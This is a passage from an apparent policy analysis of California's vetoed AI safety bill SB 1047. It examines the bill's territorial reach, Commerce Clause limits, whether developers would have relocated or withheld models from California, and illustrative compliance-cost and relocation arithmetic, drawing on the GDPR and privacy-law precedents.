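In April 2025 the full Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held in *Briskin v. Shopify* that California courts could hear a case against Shopify, a Canadian company, even though it had not singled out California. A Californian who had bought clothing online alleged that Shopify, which handled the payment, had put tracking software on his phone and built a profile of him. The court rejected an argument online sellers have sometimes made, that they do not target any one state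 because they serve all of them equally. The decision came after SB 1047's veto, but it suggests that a company with thousands of paying Californian users would be unlikely to avoid the state's courts by moving its office.

A California court could have had jurisdiction over a Texas developer and still ruled that SB 1047 did not govern the developer's preparations for a training run in Tennessee. Supporters who relied on the size of the California market tended to treat whether a court had jurisdiction and whether the statute applied as a single question.

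### The dormant Commerce Clause

Even if the legislature had clearly meant SB 1047 to apply to conduct in other states, the Constitution might have prevented it. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and courts have inferred from this a limit on state laws that burden such commerce, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts rarely uphold laws that favor local businesses over out-of-state ones. SB 1047 would have treated San Francisco and Texas developers alike, so opponents would have needed other grounds to challenge it.

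Ramaswamy relied on the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Under that test, a court upholds an even-handed law with a legitimate local purpose unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to the local benefits. He argued that the bill's burdens were tremendous and that its benefits to California were "essentially nil" because other laws already prohibit building biological weapons or attacking computer systems.

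The second half of that claim is weaker. Existing criminal laws punish people who cause these harms, while SB 1047 would have required developers to take precautions before anyone was hurt. Whether those precautions would have worked is debatable, but courts seldom strike down a safety law because they doubt it will work.

The burden on interstate commerce is easier to defend. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in every state. It would not spend another $100 million to train a separate model for California, so a California rule about training would in practice have governed the model used in other states. But this kind of spillover is common, and the Supreme Court has become more tolerant of it.

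Two Supreme Court decisions show the change. In *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), the court struck down a Connecticut law that required brewers to promise that their prices there were no higher than in neighboring states. For years, opponents of state laws quoted the decision's broad language against one state projecting its rules into another. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the court ruled against pork producers who challenged a California law against selling pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small spaces, even though almost all of the affected farms were in other states. The justices rejected the idea that a state law is nearly always invalid if it has the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere, and they read *Healy* as a case about price rules that disadvantaged outsiders.

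Ramaswamy cited the pork case because most of the justices had kept the *Pike* test. He was right about that, but he did not mention in his letter that California had won. An Iowa farmer who wanted to sell pork to Californians had to raise the pigs to California's standards. On the same principle, California could probably have required a model trained in Tennessee to meet safety standards before Californians could buy it.

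Ninth Circuit decisions on California laws suggest where the limit on the state's power to regulate conduct elsewhere might lie. In 2013 the court upheld a fuel standard that counted greenhouse gases released during production, including in other states, because it applied to fuel sold in California. In 2015 the court struck down part of a law that gave artists a share of the price when their work was resold. The state had applied the law to sales anywhere in the country if the seller lived in California, and the court found that the seller's residence alone did not allow the state to regulate a sale in New York. In 2018 the court sided with a company that had shipped medical waste out of California to be destroyed, after state officials tried to control how the company destroyed it in Kentucky and Indiana.

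The 2015 and 2018 decisions relied partly on a reading of *Healy* that the Supreme Court rejected in the pork case. Their results may still hold, because the justices treated laws that directly regulate transactions wholly outside the state as a separate matter. SB 1047's release duties look more like the fuel and pork rules, provided that the release is to Californians. Its training duties are more vulnerable to challenge, because the legislature wrote them as rules about training rather than as conditions for selling in the state. It could have prohibited anyone from offering a covered model in California unless the developer had adopted a protocol before training. That would have required the same of developers and been easier to defend.

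### Four developers

The table applies the two competing readings to four hypothetical developers. The last column assumes that a court gives the presumption against extraterritoriality its full effect.

| Developer | Could California courts hear the case? | Duties under Wiener's reading | Duties if the presumption applies in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas firm that trains in Tennessee and sells in California | Yes, for claims related to its California sales | All | Release duties and related reports |
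| San Francisco firm that trains in Iowa | Yes, for any claim | All | Probably all |
| Firm that moves its staff to Texas and keeps its California customers | Yes, for claims related to its sales or to its time in California | All | Release duties and related reports; whistleblower protection for any staff who stay |
| Foreign lab that posts free model weights and has no California business | Doubtful | None | Probably none |

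The San Francisco firm could compare itself with Oracle and argue that the regulated act, training, took place in Iowa, even though it made its decisions in California. I would not expect this defense to succeed, and a cautious general counsel should not have expected it to either.

The bill placed its duties on the developer, whose staff would have written the protocol, chosen the safeguards and launched the run from San Francisco. Any failure to meet those duties would have happened there, wherever the processors were. The Ninth Circuit's decision in *AT&T Mobility LLC v. AU Optronics Corp* (2013) gives this reading some support. The judges allowed claims under California law over purchases made in other states, so long as enough of the alleged price-fixing conspiracy had taken place in California. Renting computers in another state, which large developers do anyway, would therefore have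 been a poor way to avoid the bill.

The training duties would already have applied to any model that a firm had trained in San Francisco before moving. If the firm kept selling that model, it would have had to keep the protocol for as long as the model was available and for five years afterwards. Only models trained after the move could have escaped the training duties, and only if the people running the training had moved too. Moving the headquarters but leaving the research team in San Francisco would have changed very little.

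Wiener's reply is weaker for a foreign lab that posts its model's weights for anyone to download. On a literal reading, the bill covered such a lab because posting the weights makes the model available to Californians. But a lab with no customers, staff or revenue in the state is not doing business there in any ordinary sense, so it falls outside the test Wiener described. The Attorney General would also have struggled to establish jurisdiction and to collect a penalty from a lab with no American assets.

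An American group that gave its models away and earned nothing in California could have used the same route. This gives some legal support to Lofgren and Eshoo's worry that open-source development would move. The route would not have worked for Meta, the best-known American publisher of open models at the time, because Meta sells advertising in California and is headquartered there.

### What a company would have gained by moving

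On Wiener's reading, a developer that left California but kept its customers there would have had the same duties as before. To avoid the bill, it would also have had to give up those customers, which it could have done without moving.

On the narrow reading, a company that moved would have escaped the training duties for future models and the whistleblower duties for staff who left. It would still have had to assess its models, put safeguards in place and avoid unreasonably risky releases, and it could still have faced damages if a release to Californians led to a catastrophe. Since the release duties required much of the same testing and documentation, moving would have saved a fraction of the cost of complying. It would have saved even less for a company that already tested its models and wrote safety policies, as the largest developers had publicly promised to do.

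The narrow reading would also have put California developers at a disadvantage, because a competitor in Texas could have sold the same product to the same customers with fewer duties. This is the best legal argument for the relocation claim, but it depends on the bill's lack of a nexus clause. Wiener could have added a sentence applying the whole bill to any model offered to Californians.

Andreessen Horowitz also argued that SB 1047 was unconstitutional. If a court had agreed and struck it down, developers in San Francisco would have been as free of it as developers in Austin, and nobody would have had a reason to move to avoid it. A company could have challenged the bill in court without moving. Of the firm's two arguments, only the presumption against extraterritoriality supports its prediction that developers would leave.

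The state could also have lost only in part, because the bill's severability clause allowed a court to strike out one provision or application and keep the others. A court could have blocked California from applying the training duties to out-of-state training but left them in force for training in San Francisco. That would have affected a company's decision about where to work in the same way as the narrow reading.

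A company that moved for these savings would have been relying on a court decision that might have taken years. If it skipped the training duties and a court then adopted Wiener's reading, it would have faced claims for every duty it had skipped. The legislature could also have amended SB 1047 to close the gap, as quickly as it acted in 1915 when it extended workers' compensation to some injuries outside the state. Moving a research team is expensive and hard to reverse, and the savings might have lasted only one legislative session.

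### Territorial wording in later AI laws

In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, a narrower law that Wiener also wrote. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it applies to developers who have trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. Like SB 1047, it bases coverage on training and does not limit coverage to developers that do business in California, so a court would have to answer the same questions about a Texas developer. Those questions matter less under SB 53 because most of its duties concern publishing documents and reporting to the state.

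New York's legislature was more explicit about its bill's reach. The RAISE Act, as it passed in June 2025, applies only to frontier models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. A Texas company that offers its model to New Yorkers cannot argue that the statute has no connection with the state. A company that does none of these things in New York is exempt. The clause overcomes the presumption against extraterritoriality, but it leaves open the constitutional question about training in Tennessee.

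The federal government may force courts to consider these limits. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that discourages state regulation of AI and directs the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) described the administration's push for a uniform national policy as a threat to SB 53. A successful challenge on that ground would free developers from the law wherever they are based, including in California, which would remove a reason to leave the state.

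## Whether developers would have withheld their models from California

According to Wiener, a developer could have avoided SB 1047 only by giving up its business in California. Lofgren raised this possibility in her August 2024 letter, writing that companies might "simply not release models in California", in a passage reprinted in Opportunity Now San Jose's *Silicon Valley Reps*. Companies could have withheld their models without relocating anyone.

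Andreessen Horowitz had made the same prediction five days earlier, writing that it was not far-fetched to fear developers "cutting the state out of their developments". Lofgren cited Meta as a precedent, and the firm cited both Meta and Apple. Each company had just announced that it would keep AI products out of the European Union. Opponents had better evidence for this prediction than for the claim that companies would move their offices, because two large companies had already responded to regulation in the way they predicted. The relevance of these cases to California depends on which laws the companies blamed and which products they withheld.

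### Meta's multimodal models

Axios' *Meta won't offer future multimodal AI models in EU* (2024) broke the news on 17 July that Meta would not release its future multimodal models in the EU. The first was to be a version of Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, that could work with images, audio and video as well as text. Meta blamed the "unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment".

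Lofgren attributed Meta's decision to Europe's "precautionary rules", and Andreessen Horowitz linked it to SB 1047 by pointing out that the bill resembled the EU's AI Act, for example in how it defined AI. But according to Axios, Meta's problem was with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Meta wanted to train models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It had sent EU users more than 2 billion notifications offering a way to opt out, but regulators ordered it to pause in June. SB 1047 did not regulate the use of personal data in training.

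Meta still planned to launch the model in the United Kingdom, which has a nearly identical privacy law, because it saw less uncertainty there. It also planned to release a larger, text-only Llama model in the EU. So Meta was reacting to how particular regulators applied a law to particular data, not to the size of the model. Opponents of SB 1047 could fairly have replied that the bill would also have created uncertainty, since nobody knew how California's Attorney General would interpret "reasonable care".

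In August 2026, two years after Meta announced its EU restriction, its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* still listed the restriction for the multimodal models in Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4. Meta grants no license for these models to people who live in the EU or to companies with their principal place of business there. But a company based elsewhere may build the models into a product and sell it to Europeans, and may let its employees in the EU use the models at work.

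### Apple's AI features

In June 2024, Apple announced that it would probably not bring three features to EU users that year, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that requires the largest technology platforms to give rivals access on equal terms. The features were iPhone Mirroring, improvements to screen sharing, and Apple Intelligence, its set of AI tools. In a statement quoted in Macfarlanes' *Digital Markets Act casts uncertainty over EU launch of Apple Intelligence*, Apple objected to the law's interoperability requirements. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, called the decision a "stunning, open declaration" that Apple was using AI to disable competition.

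Meyer (2024) reported in *Some European users will get access to Apple Intelligence after all* that by August 2024 Apple had decided to offer Apple Intelligence to a small group of its European users. These were Mac users, and the DMA's rules did not cover the Mac's operating system. EU iPhones and iPads got Apple Intelligence in spring 2025, about five months after American ones.

Apple did the same thing again on 8 June 2026, when it introduced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. It announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that EU users would get Siri AI on Macs and the Vision Pro headset but not on iPhones or iPads. Apple objected that the DMA would force it to give any rival assistant direct access to users' private data and control over their apps. It had proposed launching Siri AI while it phased in a safer form of access for rivals over 18 months.

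The European Commission disputed this account. According to Chan (2026), in *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that nothing in the DMA prevented the launch and that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption. The two sides held talks at the end of June, which the Commission described as constructive, but the product was still unavailable in October. Van Genabith (2026), in *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa*, cited Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman's estimate that the delay would last about five months at best. Van Genabith reported that Gurman also sees the delay as a way to put pressure on the Commission.

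If that is right, withholding can be a bargaining tactic as well as a way to avoid compliance costs. It is more credible than a threat to move, because a company can hold back one feature on one device and release it later. But the DMA would have required Apple to change the product it sold in Europe, whereas SB 1047 would have required the same testing, documents and audits for every customer. A developer that had done this work for its other customers would therefore have saved very little by refusing Californians.

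### OpenAI's threat to leave Europe

Neither Meta nor Apple was responding to a law about AI safety. The closest precedent for such a law is a remark by Sam Altman that two former OpenAI employees cited in their letter supporting SB 1047. Speaking about the draft AI Act at University College London on 24 May 2023, Altman said, "If we can comply, we will, and if we can't, we'll cease operating", as quoted in ITPro's *Sam Altman reverses threat to ‘leave Europe’ over AI regulations*. He added that there were technical limits to what was possible.

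Two days later he withdrew the threat. He tweeted that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had no plans to leave, according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and OpenAI still sells its services there.

This episode is weaker evidence than supporters of SB 1047 suggested when they treated it as proof that such threats are empty. The final Act differed from the draft that Altman had criticized, and he had told Reuters that he expected lawmakers to soften it. He had also threatened to leave only if compliance was impossible, and no covered developer argued that it could not comply with SB 1047's final text. The episode does show that a company may quickly back away from a threat to leave a large market altogether. Meta and Apple never proposed to leave Europe, and both continued to sell almost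 all their other products there.

### The size of the California market

Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group, co-sponsored the bill. Its vice president, Sunny Gandhi, wrote in *Setting the Record Straight* that giving up all business in California to avoid the bill was "not a sensible business calculation", given the size of the state's economy and the fairly low estimated cost of compliance.

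California produces about a seventh of US economic output. Its share of AI customers is probably larger, because many of the companies that build products on other companies' models are based there. One is Apple, whose new Siri is powered by Google, according to Regnier. A developer that refused to serve Californian companies would lose some of its best customers to competitors.

A large market does not guarantee that developers will offer their models there, though. The EU has about 450 million people, more than ten times as many as California, and Meta still withheld its models there. Meta could afford to do this because it gave the models away, so it lost little direct revenue. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google charge for access to their best models, so withholding them from California would have immediately reduced their revenue.

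Gandhi's argument also depends on Wiener's reading, under which the bill would still have covered a company that withheld one model from California while selling others there. Selective withholding of the kind Meta and Apple practiced would therefore not have avoided the bill. Andreessen Horowitz read the bill more narrowly, as governing only conduct in California. On that reading, a developer in Texas could have escaped the duties on releasing a model by withholding that model alone.

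### Keeping a model out of one state

A company can block users in a single state. Sports-betting apps, for example, check a phone's location and refuse bets from California, where online sports betting is illegal. A chatbot company could do something similar, though it would make some errors with people who travel or disguise their location.

Withholding a model from California would have been harder for developers that sell to businesses. A developer that sells model access to a software company in Ohio has no direct contact with that company's Californian users, so it would have had to make the Ohio company screen them. Meta did not attempt such screening in Europe. If a developer had copied Meta's terms for California, residents could still have used the model inside other companies' products, and the Attorney General could have argued that the developer had made it available to them.

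Open weights are even harder to confine. When Meta released Llama 3.2, Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, displayed a notice that Meta had disallowed access in the EU, according to Durner's *Multi-modal Llama EU availability*. Such a notice stops ordinary downloads, but someone in Nevada could still copy the files and pass them to a friend in Los Angeles, and the developer would have no way to retrieve them.

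Nor would withholding have stopped a criminal in another state from using the model against Californian infrastructure.

### The duties that would still have applied

Most of the developers likely to be covered had their research staff in the Bay Area, so withholding their models from California would have removed very few of their duties under the bill. Andreessen Horowitz complained that the bill covered models that were never sold, which implies that refusing to sell in California would have been a poor way to avoid it.

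The table shows which duties would probably have applied to a San Francisco developer that kept a covered model from Californian customers, depending on what else it did with the model.

| Duty | Only trains and tests it | Staff also use it in their work | Sells it in other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, shutdown capability and safety protocol | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annual audit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
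| Incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessment, and ban on use or release at unreasonable risk | No | Yes | Probably |
| Statement of compliance | No | Yes | Probably |

The requirements in the first four rows apply whether or not a developer releases its model. By the time it decided where to sell the model, it would already have paid for the protocol and the shutdown capability.

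The middle column matters because AI companies use their own models. A developer would have had to assess a new model before its engineers in San Francisco could use it to write the company's software, even if no customers used the model. To avoid the assessment, the developer would have had to stop its Californian staff from using its best model, which would have slowed its research.

The last column is less certain. A developer could have argued that a sale to a Texan happens in Texas. Oracle won a similar argument about instructors' work in other states. But the people who decided to release the model would have been in San Francisco. A developer that sold its model only in the other 49 states would also almost certainly have used it internally, which would have required the assessment anyway.

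### Developers that could have withheld cheaply

Withholding would have been more attractive to a developer with no staff and little revenue in California, such as a foreign lab that publishes open weights, so Lofgren's warning is most plausible for this group. Such a developer could have added a sentence like Meta's to its license, excluding individuals and companies based in the state. On the narrow reading of the bill, this would have strengthened its argument that it had not released the model there.

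Withholding models from California would have hurt start-ups there that build on open models. Under terms like Meta's, a company's rights depend on its principal place of business, so a start-up in San Jose would have lost the right to use a model that a competitor in Austin could use freely. The start-up could have regained that right by moving its principal place of business to another state. SB 1047 could therefore have caused some companies to leave even though it placed no duties on them, a possibility that the letters opposing the bill did not mention. Several important developers would have had to exclude California for this to happen, because start-ups could still have used models from those that did not.

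### Withholding under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and no developer is known to have withheld a model from California because of it. None is known to have done so in New York under the RAISE Act either, but that law is not due to take effect until January 2027. A small lab might exclude a state in its license without attracting attention, but customers would have noticed at once if a leading developer had cut off California's 39 million people.

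The lack of cases under SB 53 is only modest evidence about SB 1047, because SB 53 is less strict. It has no annual audit, no shutdown requirement and no ban on unreasonably risky releases. A company that accepts SB 53 might still have withheld its models under SB 1047.

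## What leaving would have saved and what it would have cost

Keeping a model out of California would have left a San Francisco developer with most of SB 1047's duties, so a developer that wanted to be rid of them had to think about moving its people. A move would have paid only if

s × (C + L) + F > M + P

Here C is the yearly cost of complying, L is the expected yearly liability, and s is the share of both that a move would remove. F is the value of escaping stricter rules that California might pass later. M is the one-off cost of moving, spread over the years the company expects to stay in its new location. P is the yearly loss from staff who refuse to move and from working farther from the rest of the industry.

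Opponents of the bill wrote mostly about the costs of compliance and liability, while supporters wrote mostly about the share of those costs that a company would have avoided by leaving. That share was zero on Wiener's reading for any company that kept its Californian customers. On the narrow reading it was above zero but well below one, because the duties on releasing a model to Californians would still have applied to a company that moved to Texas.

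### Estimates of the compliance cost

Nobody on either side published a full estimate of the cost of complying with the bill. The June coalition letter, which the think tank R Street posted, called compliance "expensive and time consuming" without giving a figure. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi wrote of a "relatively low estimated cost", also without a figure. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) judged the requirements "not onerous" because developers already claimed to carry out similar risk assessments.

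The most formal study on the opponents' side was Encina Advisors' *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a slide deck on the California Chamber of Commerce's website. The consultancy concluded that "substantial portions" of California's AI industry would close or leave. It based this on uncertainty about who would be liable, and did not estimate compliance costs or the number of departures. Encina asked whether salaries and data counted toward the $100 million threshold, but the June version of the bill had already limited the calculation to computing at cloud prices. Encina also warned that cheaper computing would bring start-ups under the bill, but the dollar threshold prevented this.

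Encina put the state income tax from "one AI-related industry" at $1.86 billion, but that industry covers all research and development in engineering and the physical and life sciences except nanotechnology and biotechnology, and has 111,259 workers in California.

The only estimate made at the time of what a specific duty would cost came from a supporter of the bill. Thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047* cited a prediction market, with few traders, that gave an 81 percent chance of an audit being available for less than $500,000. Thezvi thought audits were very unlikely to cost more than 1 percent of the cost of a model's training compute.

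A later case suggests that thorough outside work can cost more. In 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used about $400,000 of computing credits to investigate an attack on Hugging Face that involved OpenAI's models, according to the California Senate's *In The News*. OpenAI supplied the credits for free. Investigating an attack is a different job from checking whether a company followed its own protocol, but the $400,000 doesn't include the investigators' time.

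California estimated that privacy risk assessments, a comparable requirement, would cost businesses $89 million to $354 million in the first year, depending on how many businesses the rules covered, according to the American Enterprise Institute. The state expected later assessments to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first.

### An illustration for a $100 million training run

The figures below are illustrative and assume a developer that has 200 researchers in San Francisco and trains one covered model a year. The audit figure uses the ceiling in thezvi's market. The other amounts are assumptions that readers can replace with their own.

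| Item | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Upper figure from 2024 | $0.5 million a year |
| Protocol, test records, reports, internal channel | 10 staff at $400,000 each | $4 million a year |
| Lawyers, and computing for the tests | | $1.5 million a year |
| **Total compliance cost** | | **$6 million a year** |
| Part that moving would avoid | One third, on the narrow reading | $2 million a year |
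| Moving the researchers | $100,000 each | $20 million, once |
| Replacing those who refuse | 20 people at $500,000 each | $10 million, once |

Compliance here costs 6 percent as much as the training run. Moving costs $30 million and saves $2 million a year, so it takes 15 years to pay for itself. If an audit cost $2 million, moving would save $2.5 million a year and pay for itself in 12 years.

Two adjustments make moving look worse. First, many leading developers already did similar testing, as the sponsors' explainer, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, noted, so they would have saved less by leaving. Second, most of the compliance cost is fixed. A company spending $1 billion on a training run would need a somewhat larger compliance staff than one spending $100 million, but hardly ten times larger, so compliance would take up a smaller share of the budget for the companies most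 certain to be covered.

On either reading of the bill, the company would have had to stop offering its models to Californians, as well as move, to escape the bill entirely. Saving the full $6 million would have repaid the move in five years, but the lost sales would probably have been much larger than the saving.

### Liability and the fear of later rules

Compliance was the predictable part of the cost. The expected cost of liability depended almost entirely on the probability of a catastrophe followed by a lawsuit, which nobody knew. Suppose a developer had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a breach that caused $500 million in damage. With a first-violation penalty of $10 million, its expected cost would be about $0.5 million a year. At a one-in-a-hundred chance, it would be $5.1 million, nearly as much as the total compliance cost in the illustration.

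Not all of that liability was new. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) says that developers already owed a duty of reasonable care under tort law, which lets injured people sue for damages. Even without SB 1047, someone harmed by a negligently released model could have sued its developer, whether the company was in Texas or California. The bill would have added a public enforcer with its own penalties and a published protocol that plaintiffs could compare with the company's conduct. Those additions matter but are much smaller than the whole of L.

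Encina had a better argument here than on the thresholds. It cited a 2023 attack that could get several leading chatbots to produce objectionable content, and reasoned that a developer might never be able to affirm that its model posed no unreasonable risk. The August amendments softened this standard by asking for reasonable care. The problem remained most serious for open models, since, according to Brookings, a determined person could remove the safeguards from one in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A cautious board might have refused to publish a covered model's weights for that reason. Moving the company to Austin would have left the board with the same choice if Californians could download the model.

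Some of the opposition makes more sense as a worry about F. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote that the only strong version of the tech leaders' case he could construct was that the bill was a "stalking horse", whose contents hardly mattered because conceding the principle would lead to much harsher rules. Aaronson objected that the same argument would defeat any AI regulation.

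The fear that the bill would come to cover more models had some basis in the legislature's documents. The Assembly committee wrote that a model trained with 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's computing threshold, might one day be able to cause critical harm, and that the definition of a covered model would then need updating. A later legislature could also have lowered the $100 million cost threshold.

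Even so, a company that feared later rules had little reason to move at once. A company loses almost nothing by waiting if the legislature gives enough warning, and SB 1047's civil penalties would have started nearly two years after Wiener introduced the bill. The better response to F was to open the next office outside California and expand it later if needed.

### What the Bay Area was worth to a developer

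Economists use the term agglomeration for the gains from being near others in the same industry. If these gains are large, P is large, and a modest regulation won't drive anyone away. California's AI cluster was dense. Encina reported that Bay Area AI start-ups raised $27.4 billion in 2023, 52.6 percent of the world total, and presented this as a measure of what the state could lose.

The best-known estimate of the gain from working in a large cluster comes from the Berkeley economist Enrico Moretti, who tracked the patents of 109,846 American inventors in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (2021). The ten largest computer science clusters held 69 percent of the field's inventors. Inventors who moved to a city with a large cluster in their own field produced more and better patents afterward. In the main estimate, a 10 percent larger cluster is associated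 with about 0.7 percent more patents per inventor per year.

Given that number, a developer in the illustration that moved to a cluster a quarter of the size would lose about 9 percent of its researchers' output. With 200 researchers who cost $500,000 each, the loss would be worth about $9 million a year, more than four times what the move would save.

But the causal part of Moretti's result has not held up well. Moretti used two main methods to show that cluster size causes patenting: an event study, which tracks inventors before and after a move, and an instrumental variable, which isolates changes in cluster size that come from elsewhere. Wiebe (2026) re-examined the data, which cover patents filed between 1971 and 2007, in a comment that the same journal accepted. According to Wiebe's summary, quoted in the blog post *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top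 Researchers* (2026), the event study used the wrong model, the instrumental variable had a coding error, and fixing both left no detectable effect. Wiebe also reports in an appendix that Moretti's data-cleaning code produces a slightly different dataset each time it runs.

Inventors in big clusters patent more, but perhaps because productive people choose to live there. The reason matters less to an AI company than to an economist. If the best researchers live in San Francisco for their own reasons, a company that leaves still has to persuade them to follow or hire elsewhere. The $9 million should be dropped from the calculation, or at least heavily discounted, and the illustration's 15-year payback doesn't depend on it.

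AnnaLee Saxenian, a Berkeley professor, wrote the standard comparison of Silicon Valley with the technology firms around Boston's Route 128, *Regional Advantage* (1994). She attributed the Valley's stronger recovery in the 1980s to its open networks of people and small firms. Gandhi quotes her on SB 1047 as saying that the Valley's ecosystem "isn't going away because of reasonable regulation that carries a small burden of compliance". That claim depends on the burden being small, which was the point in dispute, and she gave no estimate of it. She also expected a balanced regime to reinforce the region's advantage, but the veto left that prediction untested.

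The law professor Ronald Gilson offered a legal explanation for the same history in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999). California has refused since 1872 to enforce most non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival, while Massachusetts enforced reasonable ones. Gilson argued that engineers in California could therefore change jobs freely and spread knowledge between firms, which benefited the region even though individual employers would have preferred to keep their staff.

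Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of this in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006). College-educated men in the Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than their counterparts in computer clusters outside California. Rates were similarly high in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law plays a role. But in other industries, rates were no higher in California than elsewhere, so the law alone does not produce the mobility.

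A developer that left could not have stopped researchers who preferred to stay in San Francisco from joining a competitor across town, and since January 2024 California has treated non-competes as void even if the employee signed them in another state. Announcing a move would have encouraged every other laboratory to recruit the developer's staff. The illustration assumes that only one researcher in ten would refuse to go, which may well be too low.

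### Taxes, and the companies that do leave

Researchers and companies can still move. Moretti and Wilson's *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners* (2017) compared changes in state taxes with moves between states from 1977 to 2010 by star scientists, those whose patent counts over the previous ten years were in the top 5 percent. A 1 percent rise in after-tax income in one state relative to another increased the flow of stars toward it by about 1.8 percent in the long run. Corporate taxes had an effect of similar size.

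This is the best evidence for opponents' general premise that the cost of doing business in a state affects where talented people work. The effect is on the number of scientists who move, which is small relative to the number already in a state. The scientists were responding to a cost that they or their employers paid every year.

By Encina's figures, a worker in the industry it chose paid about $16,700 a year in California income tax. Texas has no income tax on wages. For 200 researchers, the California tax comes to $3.3 million, more than the $2 million the developer in the example would save by leaving, and AI researchers generally earn far more than the industry's average wage of $216,000. The developers most likely to be covered had already accepted a larger and more certain cost of staying than SB 1047 would have added. An opponent could reply that costs add up, and that any additional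 one may be enough to make a company leave.

Some companies do reach that point. In *Why Company Headquarters Are Leaving California in Unprecedented Numbers* (2022), written for the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning research center at Stanford, Lee Ohanian and Joseph Vranich counted 352 headquarters that left between 2018 and 2021. The rate in 2021 was about twice that of each of the two previous years. They blamed taxes, regulation, and the costs of labor, energy and housing. Vranich advises companies on relocation, so he knows the business but also has a stake in it.

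The count includes only departures that became public, so it probably misses many small firms. It does not subtract companies that arrived, and a head office of 20 people counts the same as one of 2,000.

In *Business Relocation and Homegrown Jobs, 1992–2006* (2010), a report for the Public Policy Institute of California, Jed Kolko used records of individual business sites and found that California lost a net 9,000 or so jobs a year to relocation, or 0.05 percent of its 18 million. Nearly all changes in employment came from businesses opening, closing, expanding or contracting.

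The two findings are compatible because a headquarters can leave with only a handful of executives, so a state can lose many headquarters without losing many jobs. However, Kolko's data end before remote work became common, and a single frontier laboratory could matter more to the state's tax revenue than thousands of ordinary relocations. The more useful lesson from Kolko is that if regulation hurts a state, the harm will mostly appear as companies that grow more slowly there or never open, which a list of departures will miss.

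### The privacy-law precedent

Wiener's main precedent was the California Consumer Privacy Act, which passed in June 2018 and took effect in January 2020. He told Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) that predictions of departures had "consistently proven false", and wrote in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that "it never works out that way". He did not name anyone who had predicted that the privacy law would drive companies out.

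The best-documented opponents in 2018 made a somewhat different argument. The privacy act replaced a ballot measure that Google, AT&T, Comcast, Verizon and, at first, Facebook had paid to fight through a group called the Committee to Protect California Jobs. The committee argued that the measure would hurt the state's businesses and cut them off from the global economy. This was a prediction of harm to companies in California, so their staying in the state would not disprove it.

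An official assessment also forecast high costs. Berkeley Economic Advising and Research (2019), writing for California's Attorney General, estimated that initial compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act would cost up to $55 billion, about 1.8 percent of the state's annual output. It assumed a cost of about $2 million for a company with more than 500 employees. The act covered far more businesses than SB 1047 would have, including many outside the technology industry.

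Later events are consistent with Wiener's account. No wave of companies is known to have left because of the privacy act, and four years after it took effect, the Bay Area still attracted more than half of the world's funding for AI start-ups. Leaving would also have made little sense, because moving would not have freed companies from the act.

The evidence does not show that the privacy act never drove companies away. The pandemic began about two months after the act took effect, and remote work and housing costs then changed where people lived for reasons unrelated to privacy. Hoover's count of departing headquarters doubled the following year. The doubling is not evidence that the act drove them out, nor does the AI boom prove that the act did no harm, because nobody can observe how many companies California would have had without it. Wiener's precedent supports the modest claim that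 a large technology industry can operate under a state law that also applies to out-of-state companies.

### When a law binds outsiders and activity still falls

The GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is a harder precedent for SB 1047's supporters to explain. Since May 2018 it has applied to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there, so a company that moved to New York but kept its European customers still had to comply. If supporters were right that such a law gives companies no reason to leave, it should have affected European and American companies similarly.

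*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture deals for technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the American companies, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6 percent, and the amount raised in an average deal fell by 39.6 percent.

Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel studied products instead of funding in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). Using data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019, they concluded that GDPR caused about a third of the available apps to disappear. The number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect.

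Neither paper is about relocation, since the apps disappeared from the store and the European start-ups raised less money without moving. But both weaken the argument that if moving would not help companies, the state would lose nothing. Young European companies tend to sell at home first, so a European rule applies to all of their early revenue. An American start-up can ignore Europe until it is large enough to afford lawyers. A law can therefore formally apply to everyone and still burden local firms more.

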